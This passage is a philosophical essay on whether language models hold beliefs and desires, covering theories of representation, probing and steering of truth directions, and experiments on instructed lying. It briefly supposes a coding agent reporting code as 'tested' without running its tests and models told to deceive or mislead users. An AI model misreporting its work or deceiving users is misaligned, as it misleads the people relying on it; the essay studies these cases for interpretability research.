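Later philosophers developed the chicken example into a general theory, which J. T. Whyte defended in 1990 under the name success semantics. They replaced usefulness with the satisfaction of desire. On this theory, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the actions it causes, in combination with any desire, will satisfy that desire. Ben's belief about umbrellas would lead him to carry one if he wanted to stay dry, to hold it over his bag if he wanted to protect his books, and to leave it at home if he wanted to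 get wet. All these actions succeed if umbrellas keep the rain off, so that is what he believes. Considering many desires also helps with the problem of the foxes, because foxes make no difference to most of the actions that a belief about poison could cause. However, we can't apply the theory without knowing what would satisfy each desire.

### Dretske on how an indicator becomes a belief

Fred Dretske started from information instead of usefulness. On his definition, a state carries the information that p if, given certain background conditions, the probability of p given the state is 1. Tree rings can meet that standard, so Dretske needed something more for belief. Stephen Stich explains what he added using a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food when a light is on:

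1. The rat has an internal state, C, that indicates that the light is on.
2. At first, C has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar.
3. Through conditioning, C comes to cause bar-pressing, and it does so because it indicates that the light is on.
4. C now has the function of indicating the light. It therefore represents that the light is on, and because it also helps to shape behaviour, it is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

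The word "because" in step 3 excludes some states that both carry information and cause movement. If a surgeon connected C to the rat's leg at random, C would make the leg move, but what C indicates would not explain the connection. Giving C a function also allows for false beliefs. If a fault in the rat's visual system later produces C in the dark, C fails to perform its function and so misrepresents the light as being on.

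As *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains, Dretske thinks a belief leads to movement only when the right motivational state, which he generally calls a desire, is present. A rat that has just eaten may see the light and ignore the bar. Hunger also matters during the conditioning, since food is not much of a reward for a rat that doesn't want it. But to discover that conditioning had recruited C, we would only need to know that something had rewarded the rat for pressing the bar when the light was on, not exactly what the rat wanted.

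### Millikan and Papineau on consumers

Ruth Millikan explained what a state represents by what the rest of the system does with it, rather than by what causes it. She used the term "consumer" for the part of the system that takes in a representation and acts or computes on it. A frog, for example, has a visual state that makes it snap its tongue and that usually occurs when a fly goes past. The consumer is the mechanism that controls the snapping, and its function is to catch food, because that is how it helped the frog's ancestors survive. The state represents whatever must be the case for the consumer to do this in the normal way. Snapping fed those ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the state represents food. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, lists "fly" and "small dark moving thing" as rival answers to what the state represents.

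This account does not require a representation to be reliable. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Millikan observes that the slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving helps only when there is danger. Similarly, a coding agent that overestimates how common bugs are would still have a state about bugs, if testing is worthwhile because it finds them.

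Millikan bases these functions on a history of selection, not on desires. An animal's needs matter only indirectly, because meeting them helped its ancestors succeed. David Papineau also bases content on selection, but he explains the content of beliefs partly by desires. He thinks a belief is true under the condition that would ensure that actions based on it satisfy the desires behind them. A desire, in turn, is for whatever results selection favoured it for producing. Someone using Papineau's theory to say what a language model believes would therefore have to find out what its desires were selected to produce.

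### Shea's task functions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows for several kinds of history besides evolution. He bases representation on task functions, which Egan sets out in his words. An outcome F is a task function of a system S if and only if S meets both of these conditions:

- S produces F in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
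- Either somebody intentionally designed S to produce F, or F has become stable because it contributed to evolutionary success, to learning or, if S is an organism, to S's own survival.

An internal state R then represents a condition C if R's correlation with C directly explains how S performs its task. Shea also allows a state to represent something by sharing its structure, as a map does. In a rat's hippocampus, cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and the rat uses this pattern to plan routes.

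None of these conditions involves desire, and survival is only one way of meeting them. An observer could therefore use them to identify representations before desires. However, Shea deliberately sets beliefs and desires aside to focus on simpler representations, such as the unconscious ones that keep us from bumping into people in the street. An activation that met his conditions would be a representation, but we would need a further argument to call it a belief.

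The requirement that the correlation explain success directly is also controversial. Frogs snap at small dark things, but this feeds them only because such things are usually nutritious. Shea concludes that the frog's state represents nutritious flying objects, because the state's correlation with them explains the frog's success without an extra step. Egan replies that the frog exploits the state's correlation with small dark things just as much. On her view, we prefer the shorter explanation because it is convenient, and that preference cannot settle what the state represents.

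### Does training count as selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives language models the sort of history these theories need. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, much as traits that improve fitness do. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error, because under either process there is a sense in which the system has a goal and can pursue it normally or abnormally.

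Training also resembles the conditioning in Dretske's step 3. Suppose a model computes the probability p of the next word being "safe" as σ(u × a + v × c). The number a is 1 for a safe drug and −1 for an unsafe one, while c is 1 or −1 at random. Both weights, u and v, start at 0. After each example, training changes them as follows:

change in u = η × (y − p) × a

change in v = η × (y − p) × c

Here y is 1 if the next word is "safe" and 0 if it is "unsafe", and η is a small positive number. At first, p is 0.5. If the training text is accurate, a safe drug gives (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and an unsafe one gives (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5. So u rises in both cases, while the changes in v tend to cancel out. The model comes to rely on a because a indicates whether the drug is safe.

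The same equations show how useful information can go unused. Once the model predicts almost perfectly from a, y − p is close to zero, so training does little to make it use another indicator, even an equally good one. This could be why the model in the example at the start of this section doesn't use b, even though b is accurate.

Even if training is a kind of selection, we still have to ask what it selects for. In pre-training, the model's task is to predict text. The truth direction that Ravfogel and colleagues found helped the model do this, but it could equally have represented the author's reliability. Shea's approach seems to favour the reliability interpretation, because a statement's truth helps to predict later text only through what it shows about the author.

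Post-training can change the task. If developers reward a model for writing code that works, whether the code has a bug directly explains whether the model succeeds. But when the reward is for replies that users like, what users already believe may matter more than what is true. Shea's theory also lets us appeal to design, since developers intend chatbots to answer questions correctly. If Egan is right, though, none of this will determine a single correct content, and we will have to choose one partly for our own convenience.

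### What is the consumer in a language model?

The later layers are the most obvious candidate. They take in activations directly, and the edits to Othello-GPT showed that they compute with what those activations represent. The next-token probabilities are less plausible, because they are the output of the later layers and don't take in anything themselves. They correspond to the rat's tendency to press the bar.

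A single token is a very small action, but one representation can guide a whole reply. A model's activations influence later tokens through the words it has already produced and through attention, which lets it draw on its processing of earlier tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which representations of possible rhymes became active before the model wrote the line leading up to them. The consumer of those representations is better described as the whole process that writes the line than as the layers that produce its next word.

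Agent software extends the process further by letting a model edit files and run tests. The software receives only text and would run the same tests if a person typed the command, so it resembles the rat's leg more than the part of the rat that uses C. But including the software changes what counts as success, from producing the right command to finding the bug. To learn whether a coding agent cares about bugs, it is better to study the model and its software together, because the combined system is the one whose actions can produce working code.

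### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein turn the idea of guidance into something researchers can test. Their four criteria come in degrees, and the better a representation does on them, the more useful they think it is to call it belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** The readings should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** The readings should come close to obeying logic or the laws of probability. They should work for combinations of statements and stay the same when someone rewords a statement without changing its meaning.
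- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- **Use.** The model should tend to use the representation to determine its output, in a role appropriate for belief.

They include accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but this would be much harder to check. Researchers have to begin with easy questions, just as an interpreter of an unfamiliar language starts with remarks about the weather and not about monetary policy.

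Uniformity matters partly because it helps researchers. If the truth direction pointed one way for cities and the opposite way for numbers, the model might still track what was true, but nobody could read its beliefs about a new subject. A failure of uniformity may therefore be better evidence about the limits of a probe than about whether the model has beliefs.

Harding had proposed related conditions in 2023 for a pattern of activations to represent a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in the right way to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein think the misrepresentation condition adds nothing in the case of truth, because a model that marks statements as true or false could always mark one wrongly.

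It is easier to test whether a model uses a representation of grammar than whether it uses a belief. After reading "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word. If researchers edit the activation to represent a singular noun instead, "is" should become more likely. We can predict this because we know which verb form should follow a singular or plural noun. We have no comparable rule for what a model should do if it believes a drug is unsafe, because that depends on whether it is trying to help.

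Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with an imaginary experiment. A prompt says that it is raining, that "you" don't want to get wet, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. The researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it recommends the newspaper, which would give some protection. The new answer makes sense for someone who no longer believes umbrellas keep people dry but still wants to stay dry. If the model had recommended the apple or produced gibberish, the edit would have changed its output, but not in a way that fits the change in belief.

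In causal use, changing a representation changes the output in some way. In rationalising use, the output changes in the way the representation's content would make sensible, given what the system wants. Goldstein and Levinstein find a similar distinction in the work of Jerry Fodor, who required mental representations to have causal powers and also to influence behaviour in ways that fit ordinary psychological reasoning. Rationalising use is much better evidence of belief, but the umbrella experiment demonstrates it only because we can take the goal from the prompt. It is harder to say whether researchers could test for it without such a prompt.

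### Evidence that models use truth directions

Early tests of use were very simple. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2 models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true or false. While the model processed each statement, they added a truth direction to its activations or subtracted it. This intervention, called steering, changed how likely the model was to answer "True" or "False". Herrmann and Levinstein consider this evidence that the model used the direction to represent truth, but point out that researchers had not yet tested this comprehensively across different tasks.

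A direction that merely made the word "True" more likely could also pass a test like this. To check, we could tell the model to label true statements "False" and false ones "True". If the direction represents truth and the model follows the instruction, steering towards truth should now make "False" more likely, whereas a direction that only promotes the word "True" will still make "True" more likely.

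*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes? (2025)* studies whether models take back wrong answers. Its probes tended to classify an answer as incorrect if the model later retracted it, even when this did not match the facts. Steering the model towards believing its answer was correct suppressed retraction, and steering it towards disbelief strongly promoted retraction. A model steered towards disbelief was also more likely to keep writing after its answer and produce information that could help it check, such as a person's birthplace. It then paid more attention to the answer it had given.

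These changes look like rationalising use, because someone who wants to be right and suspects a mistake would check. They would be harder to explain if the direction only promoted certain words. But the direction might represent doubt about the model's own answer rather than falsity in general. Researchers could test this by applying the same steering to someone else's statement and seeing whether the model stops relying on it in a later decision.

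The broadest test so far is by Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, who applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the activations that each layer passes on to the next. They also probed single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Their results differed by criterion:

| Criterion | Result |
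|---|---|
| Accuracy | Large models were highly sensitive to truth |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects |
| Use | Steering along probe directions reliably changed what the models did |

The results for attention heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard theories, including a minimal form of functionalism. Their results are better evidence for premise 3 of the argument from the inside than accuracy alone, because the directions that predicted truth also affected behaviour. But a reliable change in behaviour establishes only causal use unless the belief would also make that change sensible. The evidence for uniformity is also limited, because a probe trained on many subjects might find one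 direction that works for all of them even if the model relies on a different direction for each.

Steering can help us choose between directions that all pass an accuracy test. Ying and colleagues found five directions at right angles to each other that all separated true statements from false ones. If steering along only one of them changes a model's decisions, we have a reason to prefer that one when we attribute beliefs to the model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that a model with a whole direction for truth that went unused, or that mattered only in a few cases, would have a mental life very different from ours. Researchers also need to keep the steering modest, because a large enough push produces activations that never occur in ordinary use, and the resulting behaviour may have nothing to do with belief.

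### Believing something or only acting on it

Friedman and Duede worry mainly that models may accept claims without believing them. They take the idea of acceptance from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may plan a whole defence on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides her actions, has to be fairly coherent and may cover many subjects, so it could meet much the same criteria as a belief.

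Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, from acceptance, which depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to detect this difference, and think researchers will have to observe behaviour in many settings.

Confusing acceptance with belief would distort the desires we infer. Take again the coding agent that switches to running its test suite at a credence of 0.05, and so values catching a bug at 20. Suppose that, because the stakes are high, it works on the assumption that its code has a 0.5 chance of being broken. A probe that picked up this assumption would read 0.5, and we would infer a value of only 2. The agent's strong concern about bugs would have led us to underestimate that concern. Researchers could look for this error by varying how much harm a bug would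 do while keeping the code and the evidence about it the same. If the reading rises with the harm, the probe is probably not measuring belief alone.

### Does a language model do enough to have beliefs?

All these theories apply most naturally to systems that act. Goldstein and Levinstein do not think it matters that many language models can only produce text, because a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. Some models also control machines. PaLM-E, a Google system that connects a language model to a robotic arm, could find a bag of crisps among other objects and pick it up when asked.

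Goldstein and Levinstein take the instability of models' behaviour more seriously. Small changes in a prompt can produce very different outputs, which makes it hard to say that a model is pursuing one goal by various means. Earlier experience in a session can also change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 made higher offers if it had previously been the receiver. GPT-4's offers did not change, but it asked for less as the receiver if it had previously been the proposer. These changes could be a sensible response to having seen the other side of the game, or another case of irrelevant context affecting behaviour.

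Coding agents plan over many more steps than these games require, but Goldstein and Levinstein see complications here too. Users set an agent's goals, and many agents start each session without memories of earlier ones. Citing the philosopher Raphaël Millière, they add that post-training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. An agent's behaviour might then come from a mix of influences, including its training and the instructions of the developer and user, rather than from a single set of desires. That would undermine premise 4 of the argument.

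Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. If so, a good probe should give similar readings across sessions even when the answers vary. The second is that each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so one agent may want to win at chess while another agent from the same model wants only to write a poem. Researchers could then infer an agent's desires only from choices made within one session. This restriction would be less severe than it is with a person, who makes each choice only once, because researchers can return to the same point in a conversation with a model as often as they like, offer a different choice each time, and see where the agent switches.

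## Whether requiring use restores the circle

If a state has to guide behaviour to be a belief, researchers must show that the state a probe reads guides behaviour before they treat the probe's readings as beliefs and use them to attribute desires. They can test for causal use without knowing what the model wants, by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes, but states that are not beliefs can also pass this test.

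Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2-13B along several directions and scored each effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones. A direction found using statements about cities, some of them negated, scored 0.85, and one found using only likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. The second direction may overlap with the model's representation of truth, or it may make the answer "True" more likely in some other way. The score fits both explanations, because the model could also causally use a general tendency to say yes when it answers.

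Rationalising use excludes a mere tendency to say yes, but we can't test for it without knowing what the model is trying to do, because the goal determines which effect of an edit would be sensible. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a shopper who wants to save money and asks a model whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If researchers push the model's activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model should recommend the $75 one as the cheaper one. But if the shopper wanted to spend as much as possible, the same edit should make the model recommend the $50 one.

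Requiring use creates a dilemma for anyone who hopes to identify a model's beliefs before its desires. A test for causal use counts too many states as beliefs, while a test for rationalising use seems to require knowing the desires that the beliefs were supposed to help us find.

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a check that might avoid the problem. If true beliefs replace a model's false ones, the model should generally get better at its tasks, whatever they are. But we can't tell whether a model has got better without knowing what it is trying to do. A model that wants to mislead people but has the facts backwards will tell the truth by accident. If we corrected its beliefs, it would start saying false things and score lower on a test of accuracy.

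### Beliefs that serve many goals

One way out is to define belief by its ability to serve many different goals, so that we don't have to assume any particular one. Gareth Evans held that a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*). Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains Evans's argument with the example of a rat that avoids a food because it made the rat ill. We might say the rat believes the food is poisonous. But a person with that belief could keep their family away from the food or make sure they ate it. They could also eat a little more each day to build up immunity, or just enough to get out of an obligation.

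The rat's state leads only to avoidance, so calling it a belief adds nothing to saying that the food made the rat ill and the rat now avoids it. Wright thinks we would have more reason to credit the rat with a belief if it also moved the food to a rival's feeding place, kept its young away from it and put some in the experimenter's tea.

Evans's idea suggests the following condition:

A state is a belief that p only if, whichever of many different goals a system had, the state would lead the system to act in ways that would tend to achieve that goal if p and the system's other beliefs were true.

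Unlike Stalnaker's definition of belief, this condition refers to a range of possible goals, so an observer could apply it without knowing which of those goals the system has.

Evans used this idea to argue that speakers do not have unconscious beliefs about the rules that give sentences their meanings, because they use those rules only to understand sentences. Wright asks what else a speaker would do with such a rule if their desires were different, and finds no answer. Othello-GPT's representation of the board may be similar, since the model uses it only to predict legal moves.

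John Campbell objects that some ordinary knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*, serves few projects. Wright replies that what someone does with this knowledge still depends on their other beliefs and desires. They might describe the plot accurately, lie about it or say nothing. The reply also applies to language models, because even a chatbot that could only answer questions might use a belief about a drug to inform people or to mislead them.

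A harder objection to answer is that Evans's condition concerns what a system would do with goals it may not have. To test this, we have to give the system those goals by retraining or instructing it. Retraining might change the representation we wanted to test, and an instructed goal might not be the system's own.

### Retraining models for new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, retrained models to test whether they would apply what they had learned on one task to another. In one experiment, they gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model on a few games with these labels, and examined its predictions for other games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that relied on the board would give those sequences the same label. It would also often give different labels to different boards. They repeated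 this with many sets of labels and scored each tendency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

The tests covered several kinds of model, including a transformer, the kind behind most chatbots. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and one that started with random weights scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.62, while the one that started with random weights scored 0.84. Learning to predict moves made some other kinds of model much better at treating identical boards alike, but usually made them worse at telling different boards apart.

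The models seemed to group boards by their legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues retrained models to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict moves, but these results suggest that similar models do not readily use theirs for anything else. If so, their representations would fail Evans's condition even though they causally affect the models' predictions.

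An experiment with planets produced an even larger gap between prediction and transfer. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

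F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers used a formula-searching program to find the law that best fitted the model's predictions. It found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute this failure partly to how the model received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, and the model started with no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions each model could use. When a model could use 100, linear probes read the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and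 the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, they read the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the shape less well (about 0.9).

The models that could use more positions predicted orbits more accurately, but they were not the models that represented forces best. Liu and colleagues expect a model that represents forces to do better in unfamiliar situations. But they tested only what probes could read, so the model might be able to use its representation of forces only to predict the next position.

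These experiments used small models trained on a single task, so they are weak evidence about chatbots. They also measure what a model learns most readily from new examples, which is not quite the same as what it can already do with a representation. Even so, the Othello models with better scores tended to do better when retrained to answer ordinary questions about the board, such as whether it held more black discs than white. We should therefore not assume that a representation a model uses for one purpose is available for others.

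Larger language models may also have specialised representations. When Ying and colleagues steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, directions for one kind of truth affected its behaviour much more than directions for truth in general. They conclude that general directions may be good enough for monitoring a model, but that reliably changing its behaviour seems to require specialised ones. If the specialised directions have most of the effect on behaviour, a model might have a separate belief-like state for each kind of truth, and we would have to check whether the model uses each one for many goals.

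### One edit under two instructions

Researchers can also change a chatbot's goal by changing its instruction, without retraining it. They can then make the same edit to its activations under two different instructions and check whether the effect suits each goal. Suppose we ask a model whether a false statement is true, telling it in one case to answer correctly and in the other to give the opposite answer. Suppose also that the probability of a "yes" is 0.2 under the first instruction and 0.8 under the second (these numbers are invented). We then steer the model's activations towards "true".

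If yes-answers rise to 0.8 under the first instruction and fall to 0.2 under the second, the edit has the effect a change of belief would have. If yes-answers rise under both, the direction probably just promotes that answer.

A direction might also represent what the model intends to do. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) studied a model that had been told to lie, and found that some of its internal representations flipped. The paper acknowledges that what flipped might represent truth, intent or something more general, such as the answer tokens. We can separate these possibilities by using true statements as well as false ones. The table gives invented probabilities of a yes-answer:

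| Steering | False statement, "answer correctly" | False statement, "answer with the opposite" | True statement, "answer correctly" | True statement, "answer with the opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Towards believing the statement | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Towards intending to answer correctly | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Towards saying yes | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

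For both statements, steering the belief raises yes-answers under one instruction and lowers them under the other. Under both instructions, steering the intention lowers yes-answers for the false statement and raises them for the true one. Steering towards yes raises them in all four cases.

The test also works with more than two possible answers. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) rates answers from 1 for the truth to 10 for the best lie, and counts anything from 7 up as a lie that might convince the user. A model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia might tell a good lie by saying "Sydney". If we edited it to believe the capital is Sydney, it should say "Sydney" when we ask for the truth and stop saying it when we ask for a lie. An edit that only promoted the word "Sydney" would make that answer more common in both cases.

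A model could pass by working out the correct answer and reversing it at the last step, using the representation only for questions about truth. To test for wider use, we could ask the model which of the record players to buy to save money, and then which to buy to spend as much as possible. After we edit its representation of "75 is bigger than 50", the model should recommend the $75 one in the first case and the $50 one in the second.

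Even so, a direction that represents what experts accept could pass every version of the test, because a model might use expert opinion to answer correctly and give the reverse of that opinion when we ask for the opposite.

### Experiments with part of this design

Several published experiments include either the edit or the change of goal. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) told models to say yes to true statements and no to false ones. They then searched for directions that would make a model say yes to false statements when added to its activations, and no to true statements when removed. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing such a direction made all of the model's correct answers incorrect.

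A direction that promoted yes could have done all of this, because yes was always the right answer to a true statement. Yu and colleagues found that removing their directions had little effect on other requests, such as summarising a text, but these do not usually call for a yes or no. When they let the models use any word, some answers were "Sí" or "Nein", so the directions were not tied to particular English words, but the directions may still have promoted agreement in general. Repeating the experiment with the meanings of yes and no reversed would help to settle this.

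Schouten and colleagues found that the same edit could have opposite effects. When they moved a sentence's activations away from truth in Llama-2-13B, the probe's reading for a later sentence fell if the first sentence implied it and rose if the first sentence contradicted it. An edit that lowered the probe's readings across the board would have lowered them in both cases. But they varied the later sentence rather than the model's goal, and they measured the effect with a probe rather than through the model's choices.

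In one task from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a model reads that a character believes an object is one colour when it is really another, and then has to give either the believed colour or the real one. The paper concludes that the model keeps the two apart by how it routes information through a shared slot. One kind of representation can therefore serve different requests, although here the model is reporting a character's belief rather than acting on a belief of its own.

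Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, changed the goal without editing the model's representation of truth. They told models either to be honest, or to be deceptive and assess statements incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements was 97% under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Linear probes could predict its answers under both instructions.

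Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the facts and reverses its answer in later layers, but they acknowledge that their probes cannot prove this. They trained a separate probe for each instruction, so each probe could have been detecting the answer the model was about to give. They could have tested their explanation by steering the same direction under both instructions.

### Does an instructed goal have to be the model's own?

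The main objection to the two-instruction test is that the model may not share the goal we give it. In the simplest case, it ignores the instruction. When Long and colleagues told Mistral-7B to assess simple affirmative statements incorrectly, it was still right 92% of the time, compared with 96% when told to be honest. If steering raised this model's yes-answers under both instructions, we could not conclude that the direction only promoted yes, because the model was pursuing much the same goal in both cases. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell to 49%, roughly what it would score on a balanced set of statements by always giving the same answer.

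Researchers can exclude such models by checking their answers before steering. To do this, they must assume that the model knows whether simple statements are true, but they already assume this when they train a probe on easy cases.

Instructing a model to pursue a goal can reveal its beliefs even if the model wants something else, provided that it relies on the same beliefs when it pursues its own goals. Similarly, in a party game where everyone has to answer questions wrongly, people use their real beliefs to find wrong answers, even though they don't want to mislead anyone.

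It is uncertain whether language models do this. Poulis and colleagues found that just asking a model whether a statement was correct could change the model's truth direction considerably, so a direction that passes the test may not be the one that matters elsewhere. Long and colleagues' instruction also told the model that it was "a dishonest AI assistant", which may have led it to write as a character whose beliefs could differ from its own. Its activations under this instruction were very different from those under the honest one, especially in the early and middle layers, while those under the honest and neutral instructions were similar.

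Telling the model simply to give the opposite answer would reduce this risk, because that instruction does not mention a dishonest character. Researchers could also take a direction that passes the test and steer along it while the model makes a choice with no instruction about its goal. For example, a coding agent that cares about bugs should become less likely to run its test suite if we steer "this code has a bug" towards falsity. This result would be some evidence that the agent relies on the same representation when nobody has told it what to value.

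### Identifying beliefs and desires together

The third response is to accept that belief and desire depend on each other, but deny that this is a problem. Decision theorists already infer credences and utilities together from preferences. We could start by guessing a language model's beliefs and use those guesses to infer its desires. We could then predict how the model would respond to an edit, and revise our guesses if the prediction failed. Mutual dependence would prevent us from identifying its desires only if several combinations of beliefs and desires continued to fit equally well.

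If we have only a model's behaviour and the effects of edits to go on, more than one combination of beliefs and desires can always fit. Suppose a model says that a drug is safe with alcohol, and steering it along some direction makes it say that the drug is unsafe. The steering may have made it believe that the drug is unsafe, if it wants to inform the user, or that the drug is safe, if it wants to mislead the user. If we swap true and false throughout the model's beliefs and also reverse its attitude to honesty, we get the same predictions.

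The two-instruction test does not remove this ambiguity. Suppose yes-answers rise from 0.2 to 0.8 under one instruction and fall from 0.8 to 0.2 under the other. The model could believe the statement more after steering and follow instructions, or it could believe the statement less and do the opposite of what it is told.

The second interpretation implies that the model is wrong about almost everything, including whether Paris is in France, so we can reject it without assuming anything about what the model wants. This relies on something like Stalnaker's indication condition, since a state that normally occurs because a statement is true is a poor candidate for the belief that the statement is false. We can therefore use the way a state arises to determine which end of a direction stands for truth, and the two-instruction test to determine whether the model uses the state as a belief.

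Neither gives us a way to convert a probe's readings into credences, and we need those credences to work out how much a coding agent cares about bugs.

Instructed goals might help here too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we tell the agent to value catching a bug 20 times as much as avoiding a run of the test suite, and that the suite would catch any bug. If the agent adopts this value, it should start running the suite when its credence that there is a bug reaches 0.05. If the probe reads 0.01 at that point, we could conclude that its readings there are five times too low, and correct for this when we study choices for which we gave no value.

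We could test whether the agent responds to the stated value by changing that value from 20 to 10, which should double the credence at which the agent switches. But an agent that treated every stated value as five times larger would also pass. It would switch at a credence of 0.01 when we said 20 and at 0.02 when we said 10, and the probe's reading of 0.01 would have been right. So to set the scale this way, we have to assume that the agent takes stated values at face value. That is an assumption about its desires, but it leaves open how much the agent cares about bugs when nobody has given it a value.

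## The interpretivist objection

When we tried to set a probe's scale by telling a coding agent how much to value catching a bug, we had to assume that the agent adopted the value we stated. Interpretivists would expect us to need some assumption about desire, because they hold that the best overall interpretation of a system's behaviour determines its beliefs and desires together. Suppose a probe indicates that a model believes a drug is unsafe with alcohol, but the model's behaviour as a whole makes more sense if it believes the drug is safe. An interpretivist would say that the model believes the drug is safe and that the probe has detected something else. On this view, no internal reading could settle what a model believes before we had considered what it wants.

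The interpretivist objection goes further than the requirement that a belief guide action. Dretske and Millikan accept that requirement, but they still think of a belief as a particular state inside the system, which researchers could in principle find and edit. Many interpretivists think a system can have a belief without any such state.

### Davidson on belief and meaning

Donald Davidson developed his version of the view from a problem about translation that W. V. O. Quine posed in 1960. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine imagined a translator who has to learn an unknown language by watching its speakers. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The translator might write down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one.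 Quine thought there was no right answer for the translator to discover, because he held that the only facts about meaning are facts about observable behaviour, and these fit both translations.

Davidson added that we cannot interpret what people say without also interpreting what they believe. Suppose a coding agent reports that its code is "tested", although it never ran the test suite. It may falsely believe that it ran the suite. Or it may have read the code carefully and use "tested" to mean that, in which case its report is true. If we knew either what the agent believed or what it meant by "tested", we could work out the other. But we would still be assuming that the agent was not lying, and whether it was lying depends on what it wants.

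Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. We should choose the interpretation on which the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by our own standards. If the agent says "tested" in hundreds of sessions where it only read the code through, we should conclude that it uses the word loosely, not that it falsely believed each time that it had run the suite. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, quotes Davidson as looking for a theory that makes the speaker "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

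Davidson regarded charity as a condition of having beliefs, because he thought nobody could be wrong about a thing without being right about much else. If Ben thought umbrellas were alive, grew on trees and were too heavy to lift, we would begin to doubt that his beliefs were about umbrellas. Researchers who train a probe on truth labels also assume a model is mostly right, but only about the easy statements in the training set. Davidson's assumption covers all of a speaker's beliefs, and it applies to desires too.

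### Lewis on knowing every physical fact

Davidson's interpreter could observe only behaviour, but the problem does not depend on that limit. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, and Lewis still saw a problem. He was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", meaning how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, not how anyone could find out. The same question arises for a complete record of a language model's activations. The record is a list of numbers, and something has to make some of them amount to a belief about a drug.

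Lewis answered with six principles taken from common sense, two of which bear directly on belief and desire. The first is a version of charity that allows for people whose lives have given them misleading evidence. The same method of reasoning should be able to lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. The same basic values, combined with our beliefs or with Karl's, should also produce roughly the desires that each of us has. The second is the rationalization principle, that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to express this by saying that Karl's action should have the highest expected utility of those open to him.

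The other four principles connect Karl's attitudes to his language. One is that Karl should normally be disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy. Lewis thought there was probably a similar principle for desires but could not see how to state it.

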